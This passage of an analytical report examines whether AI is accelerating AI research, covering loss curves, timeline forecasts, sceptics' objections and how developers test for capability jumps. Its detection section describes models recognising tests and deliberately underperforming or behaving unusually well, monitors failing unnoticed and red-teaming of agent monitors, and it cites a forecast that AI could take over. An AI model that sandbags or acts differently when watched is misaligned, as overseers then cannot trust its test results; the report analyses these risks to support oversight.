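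Better data is a strong candidate for explaining the fall in loss. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained small models with every combination of the public methods and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the ratio might differ at OpenAI's scale.

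Patel and Han compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss. They considered loss on one fixed text misleading when the training data varies, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. OpenAI's chart has this weakness, because the company's training data has surely changed since GPT-3.5.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI was releasing two years of delayed work all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name of a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, while its supply of chips kept growing. On gw's account, once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and use the spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession.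 gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed Spud by five or six months, long enough for a large training run of three or four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), written well before the break, supports part of the account. It guesses that algorithmic progress on loss had been somewhat slower than threefold a year over the previous two or three years, partly because developers were concentrating on RL and on data that improves finished models more than it lowers loss.

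By a rough calculation, the delay could explain about a quarter of the fall in loss from 0.876 to 0.76. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, two years of progress is equivalent to an eightfold increase in compute, which would lower the loss by about 0.03 at the rate implied by GPT-4.5. The rest of the fall would require several hundred times as much compute, or much larger improvements than usual.

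However, the accumulated improvements might have helped more in larger runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves only 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. If OpenAI already had several such methods when it began scaling up again, they could have lowered the loss sharply even if research had not recently sped up.

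The timing of the fall complicates gw's account. The news site gentic.news says Spud is probably GPT-5.5, whose loss was similar to GPT-4.5's. If so, the two years of research behind Spud did not produce a record low loss. OpenAI may have used the research to match GPT-4.5 with a cheaper model, in which case most of the fall came from the larger runs that followed.

### AI-assisted research, and what to expect next

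AI may also have helped OpenAI's researchers find better methods, but probably not in time to start the break. A model released in March 2026 after a three- or four-month run would have started training around the end of 2025, using ideas from before then. AI tools were already writing much of the code at some companies, but the stronger tools that came later could have contributed more to the runs after Spud.

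The main explanations make different predictions about the next models.

| Explanation | Prediction for the next models | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The test favours newer models | Loss keeps falling on OpenAI's code but much less on other text | Loss per character on several kinds of text newer than every model |
| Delayed research and spare compute | Loss falls more slowly once OpenAI has used both up | The pretraining compute of each model, and when OpenAI found each improvement |
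| Better training data | The fall continues only while OpenAI can keep finding or making better data | Loss and benchmark scores after training the same design on old and new data |
| AI-assisted research | The fall continues or speeds up, even without more compute | The loss that each month's best method reaches with a fixed amount of compute |

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be the most useful single addition. If the points formed one smooth curve, OpenAI's return to larger runs would explain the fall. If the 2026 models lay well below the older models' curve, better methods or data would have to explain the difference. Showing whether AI found those improvements would still take further evidence.

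If delayed work is the main cause of the recent fall, the long-run average predicts future loss better than the recent slope. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to late 2026, loss fell by about 0.15, or 0.04 a year. At that pace, OpenAI would take about one and a half to two years to go from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, it would take five or six months. A model in that range by mid-2027 would be strong evidence that the pace had not returned to the old average, though a large enough backlog could still be speeding up the fall at that point.

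### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, 2026. It begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and, according to 机器之心, ends with the three unreleased models described earlier. The November model's loss is much lower than its predecessors'.

Techkoll reports that METR added a comparison to its earlier analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

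This is what gw's explanation predicts. A company that let its pretraining stall would show a sharper break when it caught up than a company that kept improving. AI may still have contributed at both companies, but the comparison makes OpenAI's factor of seven a poor estimate of how much AI has sped up pretraining research in general. nostalgebraist made a similar point about capability scores, which accelerated at different times at the two companies.

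The companies used different test texts, so neither their losses nor the slopes of their curves are comparable. A fall of 0.01 might remove a large part of the avoidable loss on one text and a small part on another. With enough models, the dates at which the curves bend are more informative.

A valid comparison would require OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models on the same new text and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov's study shows that this is practical for open-weight models. The two companies could do it without revealing their models' designs or the text of their private codebases.

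### What lower loss says about useful ability

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the capability that RL and longer reasoning add, as GPT-4o and o3 showed. Ivanov estimated the size of this gap by predicting each open-weight model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss.

Among models with the same loss, the ECI score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress (35% to 75%) was independent of loss. The 19 models cover only 18 months, and Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

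The relationship is harder to see at OpenAI. If lower loss reliably raised ability, a fall several times as fast should have made capability scores rise visibly faster. Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at that time. In a note dated December 5, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in that skill could have raised scores while loss was nearly flat, and slower progress could have offset the benefit of better base models in 2026.

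This explanation is plausible but tentative, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. Alternatively, the gain on OpenAI's code may overstate the general improvement in its base models. Testing the base models on a broad set of tasks with the same short limit on output would help distinguish between the two explanations.

High loss doesn't guarantee weak ability either. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter but could still be extremely capable.

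### Why loss can give an early warning

A small drop in average loss can make whole solutions much more likely. If the loss falls by d, the probability of producing a particular sequence of T tokens rises by a factor of e^(d×T). Suppose a task depends on 20 difficult tokens, and a model gets all of them right once in 1,000 attempts. If the loss on those tokens falls by 0.14, about the drop from GPT-4o to the model at 0.76, the success rate rises 16-fold, to about one in 60.

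In the RL that follows, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success rises from 1.6% to 23%, so the model gets something to learn from far more often. A real task may have many correct solutions, and its difficult tokens may improve by more or less than the average. But the example shows how a modest fall in loss could enable a much larger jump in ability during RL.

A developer can measure loss throughout pretraining, months before it has a finished model. Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. They can fit a curve to smaller runs, predict the large run's loss, and compare each checkpoint's loss with that prediction. The developer would have reason to test the base model's most important abilities before RL starts if the loss were well below the prediction. Even if the loss matches the prediction, the model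 could still become much more capable during RL.

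## Forecasting from the measured acceleration

To turn a measured pace into a takeoff date, a forecaster has to assume how much progress remains before some milestone, and whether the pace will change on the way there. Let D be the remaining progress, counted in years at the old pace. Let p be today's pace as a multiple of the old one, and d the number of years the pace takes to double. The milestone arrives after t years, where

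D = p × (d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

If the pace stays constant, t = D / p. The table uses p = 1.9, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, except in the second column, where the pace drops back to its old level.

| Progress remaining, at the old pace | Old pace returns | Pace stays at 1.9 | Pace doubles every 12 months | Pace doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 months | 6 months | 5 months | 5 months |
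| 2 years | 24 months | 13 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 4 years | 48 months | 25 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 8 years | 96 months | 51 months | 24 months | 17 months |

Compounding saves a month or two on a milestone that is one year away at the old pace, and more than two years on one that is eight years away. A forecaster who thinks AI is already close to replacing researchers will therefore get an early date with or without an explosion, and most of the disagreement is about D. Nobody knows which benchmark score corresponds to replacing a research team.

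### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of an early and rapid takeoff. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier. They forecast two milestones:

- A **superhuman AI researcher (SAR)** is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
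- A **top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI)** is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

All the authors now expect SAR in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given SAR only a 50% chance before 2029.

The group changed its forecast mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which it calculated an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the forecast, the group then reconstructed the trend in *AI 2027* and found that it reached 1.7 in about April 2027, five months later than METR's figures imply. In August, the probability of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November had been below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

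Such a surprising result could mean that the model was wrong or that the estimate of 1.7 is too high. A forecaster who fully trusted the August model would have started with a 4% chance that the true value was this high. If METR would arrive at such a figure 60% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, that forecaster should now put the chance at 20%. Lifland and colleagues moved much further, which makes sense only if they already doubted their model or think METR is very unlikely to be wrong. The 1.7 depends on AI's 80% share of the acceleration, which METR itself calls a guess.

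The group extrapolated to SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) | Automation keeps speeding up progress |
| Research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without rising |
| Research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point adds more than the last |
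| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 | The share keeps rising on trend |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | A software intelligence explosion happens |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 | Reported uplift keeps growing exponentially |

The agreement among the methods in the table is weaker than it looks, because several of them rely on the same data from Anthropic. If the company's recent progress was a temporary burst, the dates from those methods would all be too early.

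Selection also affects the February date, because few simulations reached 1.7 by November 2026, and those that did tended to be fast in other ways too. In the median simulation among these, AI already had the research judgement of a typical human researcher in September 2026. When simulations also had to show an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the remaining simulations were speeding up more slowly.

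The straight-line method is easier to check. It tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results, measured in standard deviations among human researchers. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), research taste in the group's model rises by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. At 1.9 times that pace, it rises by 5.7 a year. An AI that began as a typical researcher in September 2026 would take about eight months to reach 4 standard deviations above the median, a level found in about one person in 30,000. If it began 2 standard deviations lower, it would take 13 months. But if research taste rose by only 0.5 standard deviations for each year of progress, an AI that began as a typical researcher would take more than four years to reach the same level.

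Little evidence supports any particular value for that rate. The LessWrong user ronbodkin tested it with a variant of the model that separates two kinds of research taste. The first is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will survive in a large run, which a developer can measure and train for. The second is judging whether a better score means a better model, which is much harder to check. The variant predicted TED-AI in June 2027 when both skills improved by 3 standard deviations a year, and in February 2029 when the second improved by 0.5.

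The estimate from labour uplift depends heavily on the level of uplift the forecaster chooses as the endpoint. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a version for coding, which tracks how long the uplift minus one takes to double. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in March and a twelvefold one in October, so the extra work rose from 3 to 11 times the unaided amount, doubling about every 3.7 months. At that rate, the uplift would reach 100-fold in October 2027 and 1,000-fold a year later. The two surveys used different methods, so this calculation is only an illustration.

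### Why the group's model was wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameter values and faults in the model's structure. They call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns AI that is close to fully automating coding.

The history of their forecasts makes that plausible. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in significant part because it assumed AI would speed up research less before full automation. If METR's estimate is correct, that assumption is wrong.

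Other changes came from judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough to cut the time horizon he thought automated coding would require, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. If the doubling time stays at four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

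METR (2026) warned in January that the model was highly sensitive to how much the growth of time horizons would speed up, on which there was little data. Partly for this reason, the group preferred coding uplift by August, but its dates barely changed until METR's assessment appeared. Updating on new evidence is reasonable, but a forecast that moves by years within twelve months, first later and then earlier, is much less certain than a single month in a table implies.

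### Cotra's compounding argument

Cotra starts from her estimate of a tenfold labour uplift at Anthropic. Better models should raise the uplift again, which would bring the next improvement sooner. She writes that if this process compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

By her own account, diminishing returns mean the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, which lets us calculate what compounding would require. The earlier assumptions were that software efficiency triples every year without AI's help, that AI doubles that rate, and that output grows with the square root of labour. Under these assumptions, keeping software progress at twice its old rate requires the uplift to double every 3.8 months if r, the returns to research, is 1, or every 7.6 months if r is 2.

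Anthropic's reported uplift doubled about every 4.4 months between March and October. If r is 1, that is slightly too slow to sustain the doubled pace of progress, and progress would not compound. If r is 2, it is fast enough for progress to accelerate. Both values are within the plausible range for r, so the reported uplift is consistent with either outcome.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and says that substantially more or less is plausible. She also acknowledges that her model treats computing power and labour very simply, and that she has not seen the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report. Her argument shows that a takeoff within a year is consistent with METR's findings, but showing that one is likely would require better evidence on r and on how uplift is growing.

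Other forecasters who accept METR's findings differ widely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at slightly below 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Salvaggio reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months but allows until 2030 for it to match the best experts in every field. In the AI Futures forecast, going from the first of these milestones to the second may take less than a year.

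### Earlier automation without an explosion

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people often draw together. He updated strongly towards the first, that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. After dividing the research loop into three stages, he updated only moderately towards the second, that progress will keep accelerating after full automation.

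**From capability to labour.** He asks how much more useful research labour a developer gets from a given rise in ECI. The recent increase in labour was large for a moderate rise in scores, so he now thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to.

**From labour to research effort.** Extra labour could barely speed up research if compute for experiments were the real limit. Davidson argues that AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress by adding labour, which rules out the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck argument but not a bottleneck that appears later.

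A roughly twofold speed-up reveals little about how high the ceiling on AI's acceleration of software progress is. METR's central figures imply that AI has made this progress about 2.4 times as fast. In the CES model described earlier, with equal weights on labour and compute, that rules out ρ = −1, which has a 2-fold ceiling. But it is compatible with the 4-fold ceiling for ρ = −0.5 and the 32-fold ceiling for ρ = −0.2, so a laboratory with METR's results could already be approaching a 4-fold ceiling. Davidson also notes that some algorithms may help only in ever larger training runs, although METR found no foreseeable bottlenecks, which is some evidence against an early limit.

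**From research effort to capability.** Some recent gains, such as those from RL, came because progress was easier than expected rather than because of more effort, so Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than he had believed. He adds that anyone who doubts AI's role in the acceleration should raise their estimate of this stage instead, since something must explain the faster progress.

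That last step may not hold, because progress would also speed up if Anthropic hired unusually fast or gave its researchers unusually many chips, even if no stage of the loop were stronger than expected. Davidson concludes that the evidence isn't overwhelming and that an explosion "could go either way". He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be. But he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he doubts that society could handle even that.

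### The sceptics' case

**AI's gains may not carry over to open-ended research.** Salvaggio describes a summer 2026 study in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the people who wrote the papers grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but were poor at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and abandoning an approach that had failed. A superhuman AI researcher would need all three skills.

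Naam's figures support a similar point. He calculates from benchmark scores that the best models on September 1 should complete 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. He derives a length of roughly 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work and roughly 9 minutes from Google's, so the benchmark estimate is 133 times the first and 177 times the second.

A gap of this kind delays automation, and the length of the delay depends on whether the gap is growing. The 33-fold gap given earlier, which compares the same models, would mean a delay of about 20 months if it stayed constant and real-world horizons also doubled every four months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is only two- or threefold, which would mean a delay of four to six months. It also finds little sign that this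 gap is growing quickly. Naam's evidence that the gap is growing covers only four months at OpenAI, which is too short a period to settle the matter. But if he is right, it would be a mistake to convert AECI points into research judgement at a fixed rate, as the straight-line forecast does.

**AI may have caused less of the acceleration.** *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents this argument from a sceptic who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling that computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

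This alone leaves most of the acceleration unexplained, since 1.9 divided by 1.24 is about 1.5. If Anthropic also had twice the expected number of researchers, which would add another factor of 1.2 by the earlier calculation, the remainder would be about 1.3. That would be unsurprising, since Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR did consider hiring as a possible cause, but outsiders can't check its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

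Tadepalli also doubts the twelvefold uplift reported at Anthropic. He calculates that if researchers worked even seven times as fast with frontier models, the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than lose those models. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli infers from those answers that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

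This survey is the best public evidence against an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7, because people had to weigh AI against something they value instead of choosing a multiple. It compares today's models with one from late 2025 and so omits the help AI was already giving then, but this can't explain much of the difference because METR's measured acceleration began in October 2025. A better explanation is that OpenAI's researchers may benefit less than Anthropic's. Tadepalli himself thinks the true uplift is higher than the survey suggests, though not by that much.

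He also cites Google DeepMind, whose latest Gemini models caught up with rivals' public models even though the company seemed to have weaker models for internal use. Catching up should have been difficult if AI assistance now determined which company led. As he acknowledges, public scores don't show the gap between companies' internal models. A company can also catch up for many other reasons.

**Human decisions may limit the speedup.** OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up or pause (Fortune, 2026). Most of the tasks that agents finished successfully in four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once. These delays would matter more as everything else got faster. If a 100-day project includes 10 days of human decisions and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, and speeding up the AI's part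 further could not bring it below 10.

This argument is strong for the period before SAR but weaker afterwards, because a superhuman AI researcher would by definition make those decisions at least as well as people. People would then slow research only if the company chose to keep them involved, which competitive pressure would discourage.

**Automated research may not lead to superintelligence.** Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR's assessment concerns only AI research. It gives no evidence on whether a lack of data will stall progress in other fields. No public evidence answers his objection, since nobody has yet built a SAR and seen what it does next. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, but a much weaker reason to doubt SAR in 2027, which is the more urgent forecast for a developer worried about its own laboratory.

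**The research loop may be far too weak to sustain itself.** Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest a smaller shortfall, with research effort rising by about 9% per ECI point against a threshold of 15%. Naam wrote before METR's assessment appeared, and he conceded that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

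### The record of past forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
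| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

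Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most, but still too low. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread curves that are steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is the same step as going from 10% to 20%.

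Some forecasts instead overestimated how fast AI would progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Events have moved at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) records an error about RL. He had seen reasonable arguments that greatly increasing RL could raise METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Instead, the horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Progress was faster, but he saw no very large jumps despite much more RL and several very large training runs.

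Todd's results are a good reason to doubt that progress on checkable tasks will fall back to its old rate. They are weaker evidence about a takeoff. Many of the forecasts were too slow simply because the post-2024 trend continued, so they count as far fewer independent errors than they appear to. None of them tested whether AI research accelerates itself, and forecasts about the wider economy have not been too slow in the same way.

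The AI Futures Project's track record suggests moving its forecast slightly later. The group predicted SAR for July 2027, eight months after it published. If events again move at 70–90% of the forecast speed, SAR would arrive between August and October 2027. If the group proves as optimistic as company leaders have sometimes been, it could take until November 2028. A developer should therefore be ready for SAR in 2027, with a plan that also works if it arrives later.

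## Detecting a jump in time

Developers can use forecasts to estimate when a jump will happen, but only tests can show that a particular model has made one. Developers need the test results before their staff use the model for research, because from then on it can help build its successor.

### Five checks

Before a training run begins, the developer should first write down the pretraining loss and benchmark scores it expects, with a range for each. Without a written forecast, staff can easily explain away a surprising score afterwards. Anthropic makes such forecasts. A METR statement that Mowshowitz quotes lists forecasts of a future model's metrics among the data Anthropic shared. Anthropic removed them from METR's published assessment, so outsiders can't tell how accurate they are.

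Developers test checkpoints during the run. They can measure loss first, then test for dangerous abilities once the model can attempt the relevant tasks. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests on snapshots from several points in training. Some companies have set the interval between tests by progress instead of the calendar. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

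The developer next compares each result with the prediction, which requires a rule for deciding when a gap is too large. Suppose random error in a test has a standard deviation of 2 ECI points, and the developer raises an alarm when a checkpoint scores 4 points above the forecast. A model exactly on forecast has a 2.3% chance of setting off the alarm in any one test, but a 24% chance over 12 weekly tests. If the developer also requires a second test on fresh questions to exceed the limit, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run falls below 1%. But this also makes the alarm less sensitive. A real excess of 4 points would set it off only a quarter of the time, while an excess of 8 points, about seven months of past progress, would do so 95% of the time.

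The developer then tests the finished model again before staff use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review process for models before internal deployment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covers significant agents that only its own staff will use. Testing only before public release would miss models that a developer doesn't plan to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in August, was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release it.

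Once staff are using the model, the developer tracks how much of the research is done by AI. Anthropic has published staff surveys and an estimate of how much of its model research Claude leads, but not on any publicly known schedule.

Outside checks are much less frequent. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, but its detailed study of research acceleration covered one company and took 11 weeks.

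### How much a gap between tests can hide

The table shows how many ECI points a developer's models would gain between two tests at different paces of progress. The first pace is the trend since September 2024, and the last is a hypothetical takeoff ten times as fast.

| Time between tests | 14 points a year | 28 points a year | 140 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | 3.2 | 16 |
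| 3 months | 3.5 | 7 | 35 |
| 6 months | 7 | 14 | 70 |

At the past pace, scores would rise 1.6 points unobserved during a six-week gap, which hardly matters. At ten times that pace, they would rise 16 points, which is more than a year of past progress and more than the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

A developer can turn this around by choosing the largest gain it is willing to miss:

longest acceptable delay = largest acceptable gain / pace of progress

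If a developer will accept a gain of 3 points before it responds, the delay can be 78 days at 14 points a year, 39 days at 28 and 8 days at 140. The delay has to cover the interval between tests, the test itself and the managers' decision. Two weeks of expert testing would exceed the 8-day limit even if it started immediately. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, which raised the model's AIME score fivefold, would have finished before such testing did.

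A testing schedule based on effective compute adapts better than one based on the calendar. If effective compute grew ten times as fast, a test at every fourfold rise would happen ten times as often, even if nobody had noticed the acceleration. But developers estimate effective compute indirectly, and some large gains, such as o1's, need little extra computation. A developer could test at a set rise in effective compute or a set date, whichever comes first, and add a test after any change that might remove an obstacle to many tasks at once, such as a longer limit on attempts or a new set of tools. DeepSeek's sharpest gain came immediately after a change of this kind.

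Testing more often doesn't remove random error. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If two models have independent errors of that size, their scores have to differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At the usual pace of progress, scores take four months to rise that much.

The error matters most for moderate accelerations. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the additional gain would take four months to reach 5 points, and the test would then have only an even chance of detecting it. If progress rose to 140 points a year, the additional gain would reach 5 points in two weeks. A public index like the ECI can therefore reveal an explosion fairly quickly but is slow to confirm a doubling. Epoch AI's analysis of the acceleration that began in April 2024 includes a model from November 2025, about 19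 months later.

A developer can do better than this with its own data, because its models share some errors, which partly cancel when the models are compared, and because it can run hundreds of private tests on every checkpoint.

### Why a test can miss a jump

Evaluators have few tests hard enough to detect a jump if one happened now. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so METR gives no precise time horizon for models above that level, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first to reach. If a model solves three of the five tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so two models with very different abilities could get the same score.

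The shortage of hard tests has already affected official risk assessments. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" in that report, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic's judgement in February had rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even if none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks a model can do a job, as many as 17% of all employees might think it can.

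METR found that Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in that survey as a "no", and had left out of its argument how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the February report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also asked Anthropic for measures that would change earlier.

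A test can also underestimate a model when the testers don't draw out its full ability. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and it includes giving the model suitable tools, enough time and some extra training. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, better management software alone raised a mathematics score by 17 points. If staff build such software a month after the safety tests, the test results describe a weaker system than the one in use.

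Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts can look harmless in a test that allows one, but it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500. For tasks that a computer can check, the developer should therefore test with as many attempts as its staff could afford to make, and report the cost of each success.

More questions won't help if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than it believes. A model that recognised a test might deliberately do badly or behave unusually well. Anthropic considers strong hidden abilities unlikely, but if its models recognise the tests and change their behaviour, the results could all be wrong in the same direction.

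The developer can check for this sort of bias by comparing test results with the model's success on similar tasks during RL and in ordinary internal work. If a model completes 60% of programming tasks in training but only 20% of equally difficult ones in a safety test, the difference needs to be explained before anyone relies on the lower figure. This comparison won't help with an ability the model has never used in training or at work.

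A model's written reasoning can reveal a change that its score doesn't explain. Researchers reading DeepSeek's R1-Zero transcripts, for example, could see the model start to check its own work in a new way. If a model made the same change without writing it down, researchers would have only its score to go on.

A monitoring system can fail too. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier it uses to flag dangerous requests had a gap concerning chemical and biological misuse, which the company did not notice for eleven months. An alarm for unexpected gains in ability could also fail unnoticed. Developers can guard against this by testing the alarm on cases where the answer is known. METR has done something similar by deliberately attacking, or red-teaming, the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor AI agents inside the companies, to find weaknesses.

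### What counts as acceleration

Each leading company has set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The thresholds differ in how much acceleration triggers them and in how the companies measure it.

| Company and policy | Threshold for automation | Threshold for the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Two years of progress at the baseline pace in one year, observed or expected |
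| OpenAI, April 2025 | An AI agent is a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of model in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |

OpenAI's rule for the pace of progress is the most demanding. Its framework gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the shorter time. That step was worth 4.5 ECI points, so a company that repeated it every four weeks would gain about 59 points a year, roughly four times the recent trend. If "several months" means three, the company's models would have gained about 15 points before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. The framework also has a lower threshold, for AI that helps each researcher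 as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Google DeepMind's rule sets no number, so it could apply much earlier or much later than OpenAI's.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions of Anthropic's more detailed rule. The pace of progress must be twice what the company would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so faster hiring or more chips wouldn't be enough. The company must also think the trend will probably lead to further acceleration. The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

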